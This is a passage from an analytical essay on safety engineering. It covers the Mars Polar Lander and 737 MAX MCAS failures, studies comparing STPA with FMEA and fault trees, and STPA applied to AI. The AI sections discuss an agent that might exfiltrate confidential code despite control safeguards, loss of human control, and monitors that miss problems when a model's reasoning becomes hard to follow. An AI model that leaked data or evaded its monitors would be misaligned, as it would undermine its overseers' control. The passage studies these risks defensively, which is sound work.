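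The routine followed its software specification, although a fault that one line can remove looks like a component failure. It declared a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a sensor that had passed its check. The routine violated the system requirement, which the specification had left out. By the definition of reliability used for the railway gate, the software was reliable but unsafe. Someone who judges it against the system requirement can fairly say that it failed, so this part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the software by that requirement or by its specification.

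### Parts that each worked

The loss also looks like an interaction failure, which Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* calls a system accident. The legs unfolded, the sensors behaved as such sensors often do, and the software followed its specification. In STAMP terms, the software's process model was wrong because it included a touchdown that had not happened.

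This does not mean that engineers had to analyse the whole spacecraft to find the problem. Suppose they had written contracts for the sensors and the software:

- The sensors guarantee that any false signal while the legs unfold will end within 33 milliseconds.
- The software assumes that no false signal will last 10 milliseconds or more.

The guarantee does not imply the assumption, and anyone who compared the two would have seen the gap. The leg tests could have supplied the guarantee about the sensors. The case therefore supports the defenders of part-by-part work about as much as it supports Leveson, provided that someone records each part's awkward behaviour and shows the record to the people who depend on that part.

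That exchange seems to have broken down. JPL suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time, and that the software engineers may not have explained how their code detected a landing. Even a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have assumed that the 40-metre rule handled them.

### Too little money

The lander and Mars Climate Orbiter were a single project. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), the longer version of the team's findings, puts their combined development cost at $188 million in 1999 prices. Mars Pathfinder, which put one lander and a small rover on Mars in 1997, cost $196 million. The team concluded that the later project was underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

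The shortage led to long hours and thin staffing. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one engineer. JPL's project team had about ten people, and the laboratory's technical experts were little involved. These conditions may help explain why a specialist missed a meeting and nobody repeated a test, though the reports do not show that a lack of money caused either.

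A second fault in the same software strengthens this explanation. The software was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if the lander went too long without receiving a command. But after landing, it would not start timing until the first command arrived, which could never happen if the main receiver had failed during the descent. The tests missed the problem because the testers always sent commands after the simulated landing. This fault was less serious because a separate sequence would usually have made the switch a few days later, but it had passed through the same reviews.

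Even so, investigators usually find more than one fault when they search a large program after an accident, even if the project was well funded. The independent team compared only six missions, three of them successful, and already knew the outcomes when it compared them. One of the successes, Deep Space 1, also began with too little margin, but its managers were able to delay the launch and drop some of its goals. The lander had a fixed launch window because opportunities to fly to Mars come about 26 months apart.

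### What would have prevented it

Changes at several levels could have saved the lander from this fault, with different degrees of certainty:

| Level | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Clear the stored indication at every reading | Prevents the early shutdown |
| Requirements | Tell the programmers about the false signals and require the software to ignore them | A unit test would have caught the fault, according to JPL |
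| Testing | Unfold the legs again after correcting the wiring | Might have exposed the fault |
| Organisation | Pay for a second engineer in key areas and bring the sensor engineer to the code review | Makes it more likely that someone notices |

The board also thought, in hindsight, that it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres. That would have kept out the false signals, but it would also have changed the processor's load seconds before landing, which the early start was meant to avoid. Clearing the stored indication discards any false signal without causing that change in load.

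The evidence best fits an interaction failure, and the most useful repair would have been to the requirements. The programmers could have added the missing line at almost no cost, but only if they had known that the sensors gave false signals. More money would have been less certain to fix this fault, though extra reviewers might also have found the fault in the radio software, which the missing line would not have fixed.

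## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software and its redesign

False sensor readings led to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. The readings activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added to correct the aircraft's handling. The engines were too large for the old position, so Boeing had moved them, and their new position created the handling problem.

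### Larger engines and a lighter control column

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what followed. The 737 sits low because it dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags by hand. The previous generation's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger ones farther forward and higher up.

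The new position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Increasing this angle adds lift until the wing stalls, or loses lift, and the pilots usually have to push the nose down to recover. A small vane on each side of the 737's nose measures the angle.

Regulations require the control column to resist as a pilot pulls back towards a stall, but in some manoeuvres the MAX's column felt lighter than they allow. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then chose software that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevator, so that the pilot would have to pull harder.

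MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. According to the FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), later tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the regulations with or without MCAS. Boeing needed the software to give the control column the right feel in conditions airline pilots seldom meet.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It would act only if the aircraft was both at a high angle of attack and pulling a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

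In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let the software move it farther, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the high g-force condition, because an aircraft slowing towards a stall does not meet it. This left the angle of attack as the trigger, and MCAS read it from only one of the two vanes, alternating between them from flight to flight.

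In a fault tree, the first version of MCAS would have had an AND gate, because it needed both a high vane reading and a high g-force to activate. The second version had no such gate, so one faulty vane could activate it in level flight. A false activation was also more dangerous, because the second version could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees rather than 0.6. At 0.27 degrees per second, that would take about nine seconds rather than two.

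Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version uses at least two sensors, acts once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can also stop it by pulling back on the stick.

Several Boeing engineers asked about weaknesses in the MAX version of MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the tail, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was not true. At a meeting a week later, participants considered a falsely high reading and decided that no redesign was needed, partly because they expected the effect of MCAS to be small compared with the reactions of other systems.

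### The four-second assumption

The protection MCAS needed depended on how severe the effects of an unwanted activation could be. The single-failure rule covers only catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had rated the worst case it tested as hazardous, one class lower. The House committee found that Boeing's assessment did not require a second sensor.

The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and cut power to the stabiliser's motor in about four seconds. Boeing had evidence that this assumption could be wrong. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, because some pilots might not react quickly enough. They kept it at hazardous, citing pilots' training and teamwork.

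Boeing repeated the four-second and ten-second findings in almost the same words in six versions of an internal document from July 2015 to June 2018, even though it more than quadrupled the stabiliser movement during that period. The findings came from assessments that covered only tight turns. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the low-speed version of the software.

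The four-second figure was not peculiar to Boeing. FAA guidance made a similar assumption, and the panel could find no studies to support it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other alarms that would accompany an unwanted MCAS activation in a real sensor failure. A vane that reads too high can also trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and cause incorrect airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing's measurements of how quickly pilots responded therefore did not account for the need to recognize the MCAS activation among several simultaneous symptoms.

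### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The accident began with a repair in which a workshop miscalibrated a vane. Mechanics then fitted the vane to the aircraft, and nobody noticed the error. The standard installation test would have revealed it, but investigators could not establish that the mechanics had done the test properly.

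Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, the sequence was as follows:

1. The vane indicated a dangerously high angle of attack, so MCAS pushed the nose down.
2. A pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back, which interrupted MCAS.
3. When the pilot released the switch, the software reset itself. Five seconds later, with the vane still reading high, it pushed the nose down again.
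4. Each push moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, whatever its position. Unless the pilots had fully reversed the last push, the tail ended up farther out of place.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without correction.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They used the cut-out switches, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely. The FAA concluded too readily from this one case that an average crew with no warning could work out what was wrong and deal with it.

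On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. The FAA intended the procedure as a temporary measure and had told Boeing to change the software. Until Boeing did so, safety depended on pilots carrying out the procedure in time, much as the DC-10's first fix had relied on the person closing the cargo door.

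Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again acted on a false reading and activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing had assumed.

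### Seven issues and their fixes

The aircraft still needed MCAS, or something comparable, to meet the rules on column forces, so Boeing kept it. The FAA listed seven issues to resolve before the MAX could fly again:

| Issue | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1. One sensor could set off MCAS | The software compares both sensors |
| 2. MCAS could activate repeatedly | It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and resets only after the angle falls |
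| 3. Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | The software stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
| 4. Crews could not manage the failure in time | Boeing revised or added eight procedures and expanded training |
| 5. The alert for disagreeing sensors did not always work | It now works on every MAX |
| 6. A flight-control computer could move the stabiliser wrongly | Two computers check each other |
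| 7. A workshop had miscalibrated a sensor | The repair manual adds an independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft |

The fifth issue resembles the Linux bugs that appeared only when a feature was off. The alert was meant to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working alert.

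Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. So if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for long enough, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The threshold can't be much lower, because the airflow naturally differs between the two sides of the nose and the sensors are not exact.

A smaller error can still get through, so the software also filters the readings. It takes the median of the two current readings and its previous result. Suppose the right vane stays at 3 degrees while a loose left vane flickers between 3 and 7. The readings never differ by more than 4 degrees, so the comparison does not turn MCAS off. If the previous result was 3, the median stays at 3 and the flicker has no effect.

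If the software detects an electrical fault in one vane, it continues using the other. A second fault on the same flight could then trigger MCAS wrongly. The FAA considers this extremely improbable, and the limits on MCAS should still let the pilots control the aircraft.

Boeing began the redesign by changing when MCAS activated and reset. In 2019, during a wider review of the stabiliser system, Boeing and the FAA found the sixth issue, a very unlikely failure inside a flight-control computer that could also move the stabiliser. This failure required the pilots to respond in time, and the FAA no longer accepted relying on that for either a sensor or a computer failure. Because the four-second assumption had proved unreliable, the engineers had to re-examine other failures that required a quick response.

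Each computer now calculates what the stabiliser should do and compares the result with the commands both computers send. Each computer blocks the other's commands if they are wrong for a total of one second. At the speed MCAS moves the stabiliser, this limits the error to about a quarter of a degree.

During test flights, the new software triggered a warning light because the two computers were working from slightly different data, so Boeing revised the software again. The FAA's review also found that some of the stabiliser's wiring was too close together to meet a 2007 rule. A single short circuit might have affected wires that were supposed to be separate, so Boeing rerouted them.

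The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. Its review had taken more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours. In some of the tests, four airline crews flew simulated failures, including a vane that read 40 degrees wrong and one that broke off during take-off.

### A third source of data

After the redesign, a faulty vane should no longer make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but it can still set off a false stall warning and leave the pilots with a long checklist. To address this, a law passed in December 2022 requires the MAX fleet to be fitted, at Boeing's expense, with a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

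The third source is software rather than another vane. It monitors five measurements to detect wrong angle-of-attack signals, which it then suppresses, as a Boeing executive explained in Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*. This protects MCAS and the other systems that use the signal. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) emphasises that pilots will have much less to do after a failure.

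The law's deadlines depended on approval of the largest model, the 737-10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026. As Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, new MAX aircraft must have the additions from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, so passengers may fly on a MAX without them for almost three more years. In early December 2026, Canada expected to approve the model within weeks, according to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026). The FAA had certified the smallest model, the 737-7, in August, after changes to systems including its flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

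Another recent problem, freezing angle-of-attack sensors, shows why a third source might help. In August 2026 the FAA proposed an order to address it on 737s. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*, traces the proposal to false stall warnings from frozen vanes on another airliner, the MD-90. Ice is a possible common-cause failure because it could freeze both vanes at about the same angle. Their readings would then agree, and comparing them would not reveal the fault. A check that uses other measurements is more likely to detect it.

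The MAX has also had serious problems unrelated to MCAS. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production nearly two years after*). In September 2026 airlines refused to use Boeing's newest flight-management software because someone had identified a risk in it. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* describes how Boeing returned to an earlier version.

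### Which explanation fits

Defenders of part-by-part work have a strong case that Boeing neglected ordinary precautions. An FMEA entry for an angle-of-attack vane that reads too high should show MCAS pushing the nose down. A Boeing engineer had asked about this failure in a single sentence, and the tanker's version of MCAS already used a second sensor. MCAS also violated Boeing's own requirements that it not interfere with piloting or dive recovery.

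In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The single-failure rule did not apply at the hazard rating Boeing had chosen. Choosing the right rating required knowing what other effects a faulty vane would have in the cockpit, how pilots would interpret them, and how several MCAS activations would add up. An engineer could not learn all this by studying MCAS alone.

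This supports Leveson's view, although both crashes began with a false sensor reading and so were not pure interaction failures. In STAMP's terms, the software's process model was wrong about the aircraft's angle, and most pilots had no model of MCAS because they did not know it existed. The House committee quotes another official review as noting that nobody had been required to assess the safety of the whole system in operation.

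The committee puts more weight on concealment and weak oversight. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the change, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second simulator result.

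Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence but objected to how Boeing had described it. The committee said it was hard to know whether the company had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement.

Better disclosure might have changed the outcome. MCAS appeared in two certification plans, and by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel thought a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

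But concealment cannot explain why Boeing's engineers, who had access to the relevant facts, decided that the problem did not matter. Knowledge of those facts was also scattered across the company, and the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

Relying on a single sensor was the clearest mistake, and an ordinary rule already existed to prevent it. The rule did not work because it depended on a judgement about the whole cockpit. Boeing got that judgement wrong, and the FAA was poorly placed to correct it. Better work on the parts could have prevented the crashes, but only if someone had first understood how they would affect the pilots.

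### Separate fixes and a joint review

Nearly all the changes that returned the MAX to service were local. Boeing kept the engines where they were and did not redesign the tail. Engineers added a comparison between sensor readings and limits on the software's commands, and each change addressed a problem that takes one sentence to describe. This is good evidence that a set of specific fixes can remove hazards from a complicated aircraft.

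However, the engineers checked those fixes together. Boeing did separate safety assessments using FMEA, fault trees and similar methods. It then combined its analysis of the speed trim system, including MCAS and the systems connected to it, in a single document so that FAA reviewers could follow a failure from one system to the next. If the work had stopped at the first three issues, the aircraft could have returned to service with the computer fault still in place. The misleading warning light appeared only when Boeing flew the new software.

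The engineers also had flight data from the Lion Air crash, a grounded fleet and more than a year and a half. Their success shows that they could find repairs that worked together once they knew what had gone wrong, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found the problem beforehand. Many of the methods were old, so the improvement may have come mainly from applying them to more of the aircraft at once.

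## Whether whole-system hazard analysis finds more

If Leveson is right, an STPA should find hazards that an FMEA or a fault tree of the same design would miss. This is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to compare the results with. Researchers have instead either checked whether each method found an accident that had already happened or compared the methods' lists with each other.

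### A blind comparison on a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for electricity companies. One of its managers told a committee of the American nuclear regulator that the companies' engineers found traditional methods less effective on digital controls than they would like (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013).

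EPRI gave several teams the same design for a plant safety system. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson says that independent expert teams used fault trees, FMEA and other established methods, while two students from her side did an STPA in two weeks. After handing in their work, the teams learned that a plant with this design had already had a very serious event. By Leveson's account, only the STPA had found what happened.

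The system uses steam to drive a turbine, which pumps water into the reactor. A controller sets the turbine's speed by adjusting a valve. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, stresses that no component failed in the real event. His charts suggest that the turbine began to speed up before the controller received the signal to take over, and then reached the speed at which it shuts itself down. The STPA had listed this cause, a signal that could arrive too late if a switch on the steam supply was set too high.

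This was an interaction failure, as Leveson would expect. But the matching entry was one of 14 possible causes that Thomas lists for a single unsafe command, and a longer list is more likely to include whatever happened. It would help to know how long each team's list was and whether an engineer would have acted on that entry. The test also covered only one event, and a method that finds half of all such events would pass it half the time.

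Students did better than experts, which seems to count in STPA's favour. However, both accounts come from the people who wrote the STPA handbook, and NRC's transcript lists Thomas as a member of EPRI's team. EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems, and engineers later combined STPA with fault trees.

Leveson also describes a case in which the analysis came before the accident. Two naval escort vessels with automatic positioning had run into each other twice during tests. An STPA found scenarios that the Navy's fault trees and failure analysis had missed, but the Navy did not act on them. Within two months of entering service, the system was involved in a collision with a submarine, in a way the STPA had described. This prediction is better evidence than an explanation after the accident, but it is again one case, reported by the method's inventor.

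### Two analysts and one car

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already done an STPA of the system. Beer, who had 20 years of industrial experience, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

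The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. Their table gives a slightly different picture. Two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards:

| | Number of distinct hazards |
|---|---|
| Found by both | 11 |
| Found only by STPA | 11 |
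| Found only by FMEA | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

The FMEA missed that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason. The STPA missed that the car could fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, and that an attacker could imitate one of the sensors. The failure to switch is a surprising omission because STPA concentrates on control, and another analyst using the method might well have found it.

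The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. The STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards that the FMEA found. If it found the same share of all the hazards in the system, the total is

22 ÷ (11/19) = 38

which leaves about 8 that neither found. This assumes that a hazard one analyst finds is no easier than average for the other. If some hazards are hard for everyone, as some inputs were for the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the true number is higher.

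The two methods found similar types of hazard. FMEA can find interactions between components, since some of the hazards that both methods found were of this type, although none of those that only FMEA found were. Neither analyst recorded any human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, although the driver has to react to the warning and can override the brakes.

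The STPA described causes in more detail, including delayed messages. Only the FMEA ranked its hazards, by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while the attack scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead, since an attack could still be very dangerous.

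Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. But the study is strong evidence against dropping FMEA, because 8 of the 30 hazards would have been missed without it.

### Twenty-one students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had more participants. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA, using each method on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

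The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote down, and how many different types these covered. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all types | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", gives each method's share of everything the three groups wrote about a system, so it adds up to 100 per cent. Recall usually means the share of the correct answers that someone found, but nobody checked these lists against a set of known hazards. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into two. In the second column, which is harder to inflate, STPA's lead over FMEA is small.

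STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA but, on these averages, still produced about 10 per cent more requirements per minute. The extra time was therefore not wasted if the requirements were good.

The students worked in groups, so the experiment produced only nine analyses, three for each method. The students were also beginners, so the result may not hold for engineers who have used fault trees for years.

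### Who ran the comparisons

Leveson says that hundreds of evaluations have compared STPA with older methods and that all of them favour STPA. She also says that every evaluation that measured effort found that STPA needed "orders of magnitude" less. But one of the two university studies found that the methods identified nearly equal numbers of hazards with about equal effort, and in the other STPA took the longest.

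The developers' own comparisons favour STPA more clearly. In a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, which Sulaman and colleagues summarise, STPA found every cause that the older methods had found, and more. Leveson reports the same result for the warning system of a Black Hawk helicopter. When Beer and Sulaman worked separately, each missed hazards that the other found.

This could have happened without anyone cheating, because people who invent a method are usually very good at using it and may choose systems that suit it. The university researchers weren't entirely independent either, since a member of the Stuttgart group was developing software for STPA. Together, the studies support using STPA alongside the older methods, at least for systems with a lot of software, but they don't show that it can replace them.

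The order of work may matter too. EPRI's manager told the committee that an FMEA might shrink from 1,000 pages to 100 if engineers first worked down from the accidents they cared about, though he said the figures were a guess.

### STPA applied to an AI agent

AI companies' published safety policies describe finding hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a more systematic method to a safety argument that other researchers had already sketched. The argument concerns an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to send the company's confidential code outside. The argument comes from AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them.

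In the original plan, one team builds the safeguards and another attacks them before deployment. Mylius assumed that this testing was complete and asked what could still go wrong in use. The control structure included the company's staff, the agent and the software that monitors it. Mylius chose one hazard from a list of 18, the agent sending sensitive data out, and analyzed it by working through the commands that people and programs give each other.

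Some of the resulting problems involve people, such as staff shutting the agent down too late after an attempted leak, or a human reviewer approving malicious work. In another, a program orders a safeguard to run but the safeguard has no effect, as happened with the stuck water valve at the English reactor. Someone at the company could check whether the safety argument deals with each entry in the table.

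Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to existing measures such as model evaluations. The exercise demonstrates STPA, but no second team analysed the same deployment in a workshop for comparison, so the company's experts might have thought of most of these problems without it. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this too is a judgement made in hindsight.

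### Loss of control without alignment

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems. The fit looks natural because STAMP already treats accidents as failures of control. The paper goes through the parts of a simple control loop, including the controller's process model, the sensors and the delays, and provides prompts for each about what could go wrong if AI is involved. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

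The paper's framework does not try to address alignment or settle whether anyone should train more capable systems. The paper says it is an open question, with no evidence yet, whether the framework can be used for AI at least as capable as people. It also does not fully deal with groups of agents or systems that modify their own training.

The exclusion of alignment is a serious limit. A programmer could follow the rules STPA produced for the English reactor's software, but a rule that an AI agent must not pursue the wrong goal only restates the alignment problem. STPA is more useful for the arrangements around the model, such as who can stop it and how quickly they would learn that they need to stop it.

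### One safety case or several

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the idea in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. A safety case can only address hazards that someone has identified, so Mylius thinks nobody can place high confidence in one without a systematic way of finding hazards.

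Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and update it until they retire the system. In much of the work on AI, researchers instead wait until a model is finished and then argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that passing its tests is only part of the case for its safety.

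Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the safety argument by stage. Hilton and colleagues had proposed, among other things, a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues think this loses sight of how the stages affect each other. For example, a company might adopt a training method that makes a model more capable but its written reasoning harder to follow. The team writing the pretraining case may see no danger in that. Another team may later base its deployment case on monitors that read the reasoning. Each case could look sound to its own reviewers even though the monitors miss the problems they were meant to catch.

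There are good reasons to divide the argument, however. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework Feakins and colleagues criticise, focused on deployment decisions and said that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training. A company makes these decisions at different times and with different evidence, because it has no model to test before training. A model can also do harm before its release, if staff use it internally or someone steals it. If a company waited until it could write one complete case, it would have to start training without any case.

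The disagreement is also narrowed by two points that Feakins and colleagues accept: Hilton and colleagues do discuss steps during development, and safety cases elsewhere include analyses of single components. Separate cases could work if each one listed its assumptions about the others, as contracts do for components, and someone checked those assumptions whenever a case changed. The pretraining case in the example would then have to include a guarantee that monitors could still follow the model's reasoning.

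Ryan Greenblatt's objection is more basic. He doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that deserve high confidence, and he would rather they focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers collect evidence for a proper safety case throughout development. They agree that a safety case written to confirm a decision already made is worthless. Safety engineers call this "paper safety".

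### What a fair test would need

EPRI's comparison had the right basic design, because the teams did not know about the event. A better version would go as follows:

1. Collect the designs of many systems that later had a serious accident or a near miss, and keep the events secret.
2. Assign teams to STPA, FMEA, fault trees or a combination at random, with equal training and time.
3. Limit how many scenarios each team can submit, so that nobody wins by writing a longer list.
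4. Ask judges who do not know which method a team used whether its list describes the event.

People with no stake in any of the methods should run the test and publish every result.

It would have to be large. Suppose STPA finds 60 per cent of the events and FMEA finds 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of analyses needed with each method is about

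(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The Stuttgart experiment had three. Ten teams per method could reach the target if each analysed nine or ten systems, though results from the same team would not be fully independent.

For AI, the natural comparison would pit STPA against the workshops that companies hold now. Companies could supply incidents they have not made public and describe the safeguards that were in place beforehand. Using undisclosed incidents would matter even more if the teams used AI models for part of the analysis, as Mylius suggests, because a model's training data may include reports of public incidents.

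## Improvements to AI models that made the system worse

AI developers have published several cases in which they improved one part of a system and the whole got worse. D. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 that in machine-learning systems "changing anything changes everything". A programmer can usually replace a sorting routine without affecting the rest of a program, because the new version can meet the same exact description of what the routine must do. A trained model rarely has such a description, and other models that use its output learn to work with whatever it produces, including its mistakes.

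### How a better model can make the next one worse

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines an improvement to a model as self-defeating if the model does better on its own test but a second model that uses its output does worse, even after developers retrain the second model. Without the retraining condition, the definition would also cover cases where the second model had not yet adjusted to its new input.

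Developers could avoid some of these cases by training all the models together, so that each adapts to the others. This is often impractical because a large system may contain thousands of models, some supplied by other companies, and teams retrain them on different schedules.

Suppose a fire alarm combines two models, one that analyses camera images and one that analyses sound. The camera model detects 90 out of 100 fires. The sound model detects only 80, but these include the 10 that the camera model misses, so the alarm detects all 100. A team then replaces the sound model with one that detects 90 fires, but they are the same 90 that the camera model detects, so the alarm now detects only 90. Retraining the part that combines the two models cannot help, because neither model detects the other 10 fires. Dung and Mai made a similar point about alignment techniques, which can be worth having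 because they fail in different cases.

Wu and colleagues split the error of such a system into parts, to show where the damage can come from. Take an upstream model whose output goes to a downstream model, and define four levels of average error for the downstream task:

- E₀ is the lowest error that any system could achieve.
- E₁ is the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve with this upstream model's output.
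- E₂ is the lowest error that a downstream model of the type the developers chose could achieve with that output.
- E₃ is the error of the downstream model they actually get from training.

The avoidable error is then

E₃ − E₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

The term E₁ − E₀ is the upstream error. It grows if the upstream model stops passing on information the task needs, as in the fire alarm example. For example, a model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may also start to describe all dogs the same way, so a downstream model can no longer tell the breeds apart.

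The term E₂ − E₁ is the downstream approximation error. It grows if the output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. For example, a model that can only separate two groups with a straight line may do worse when more accurate data require a curve. The term E₃ − E₂ is the downstream estimation error, which grows if the new output requires a more complicated rule and there are too few training examples to find it. An improvement is self-defeating if the total increase in the terms that grow exceeds the total decrease in those that shrink.

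### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also found the effect in a realistic vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side record the same scene, and each object appears at a slightly different position in the two images. A model estimates this shift, called the disparity, and a formula converts it into a distance:

distance = C ÷ disparity

where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 means that the object is 10 metres away, and an error of one unit changes this by about 26 centimetres. A disparity of 10 means 40 metres, and the same error changes the distance by more than 4 metres.

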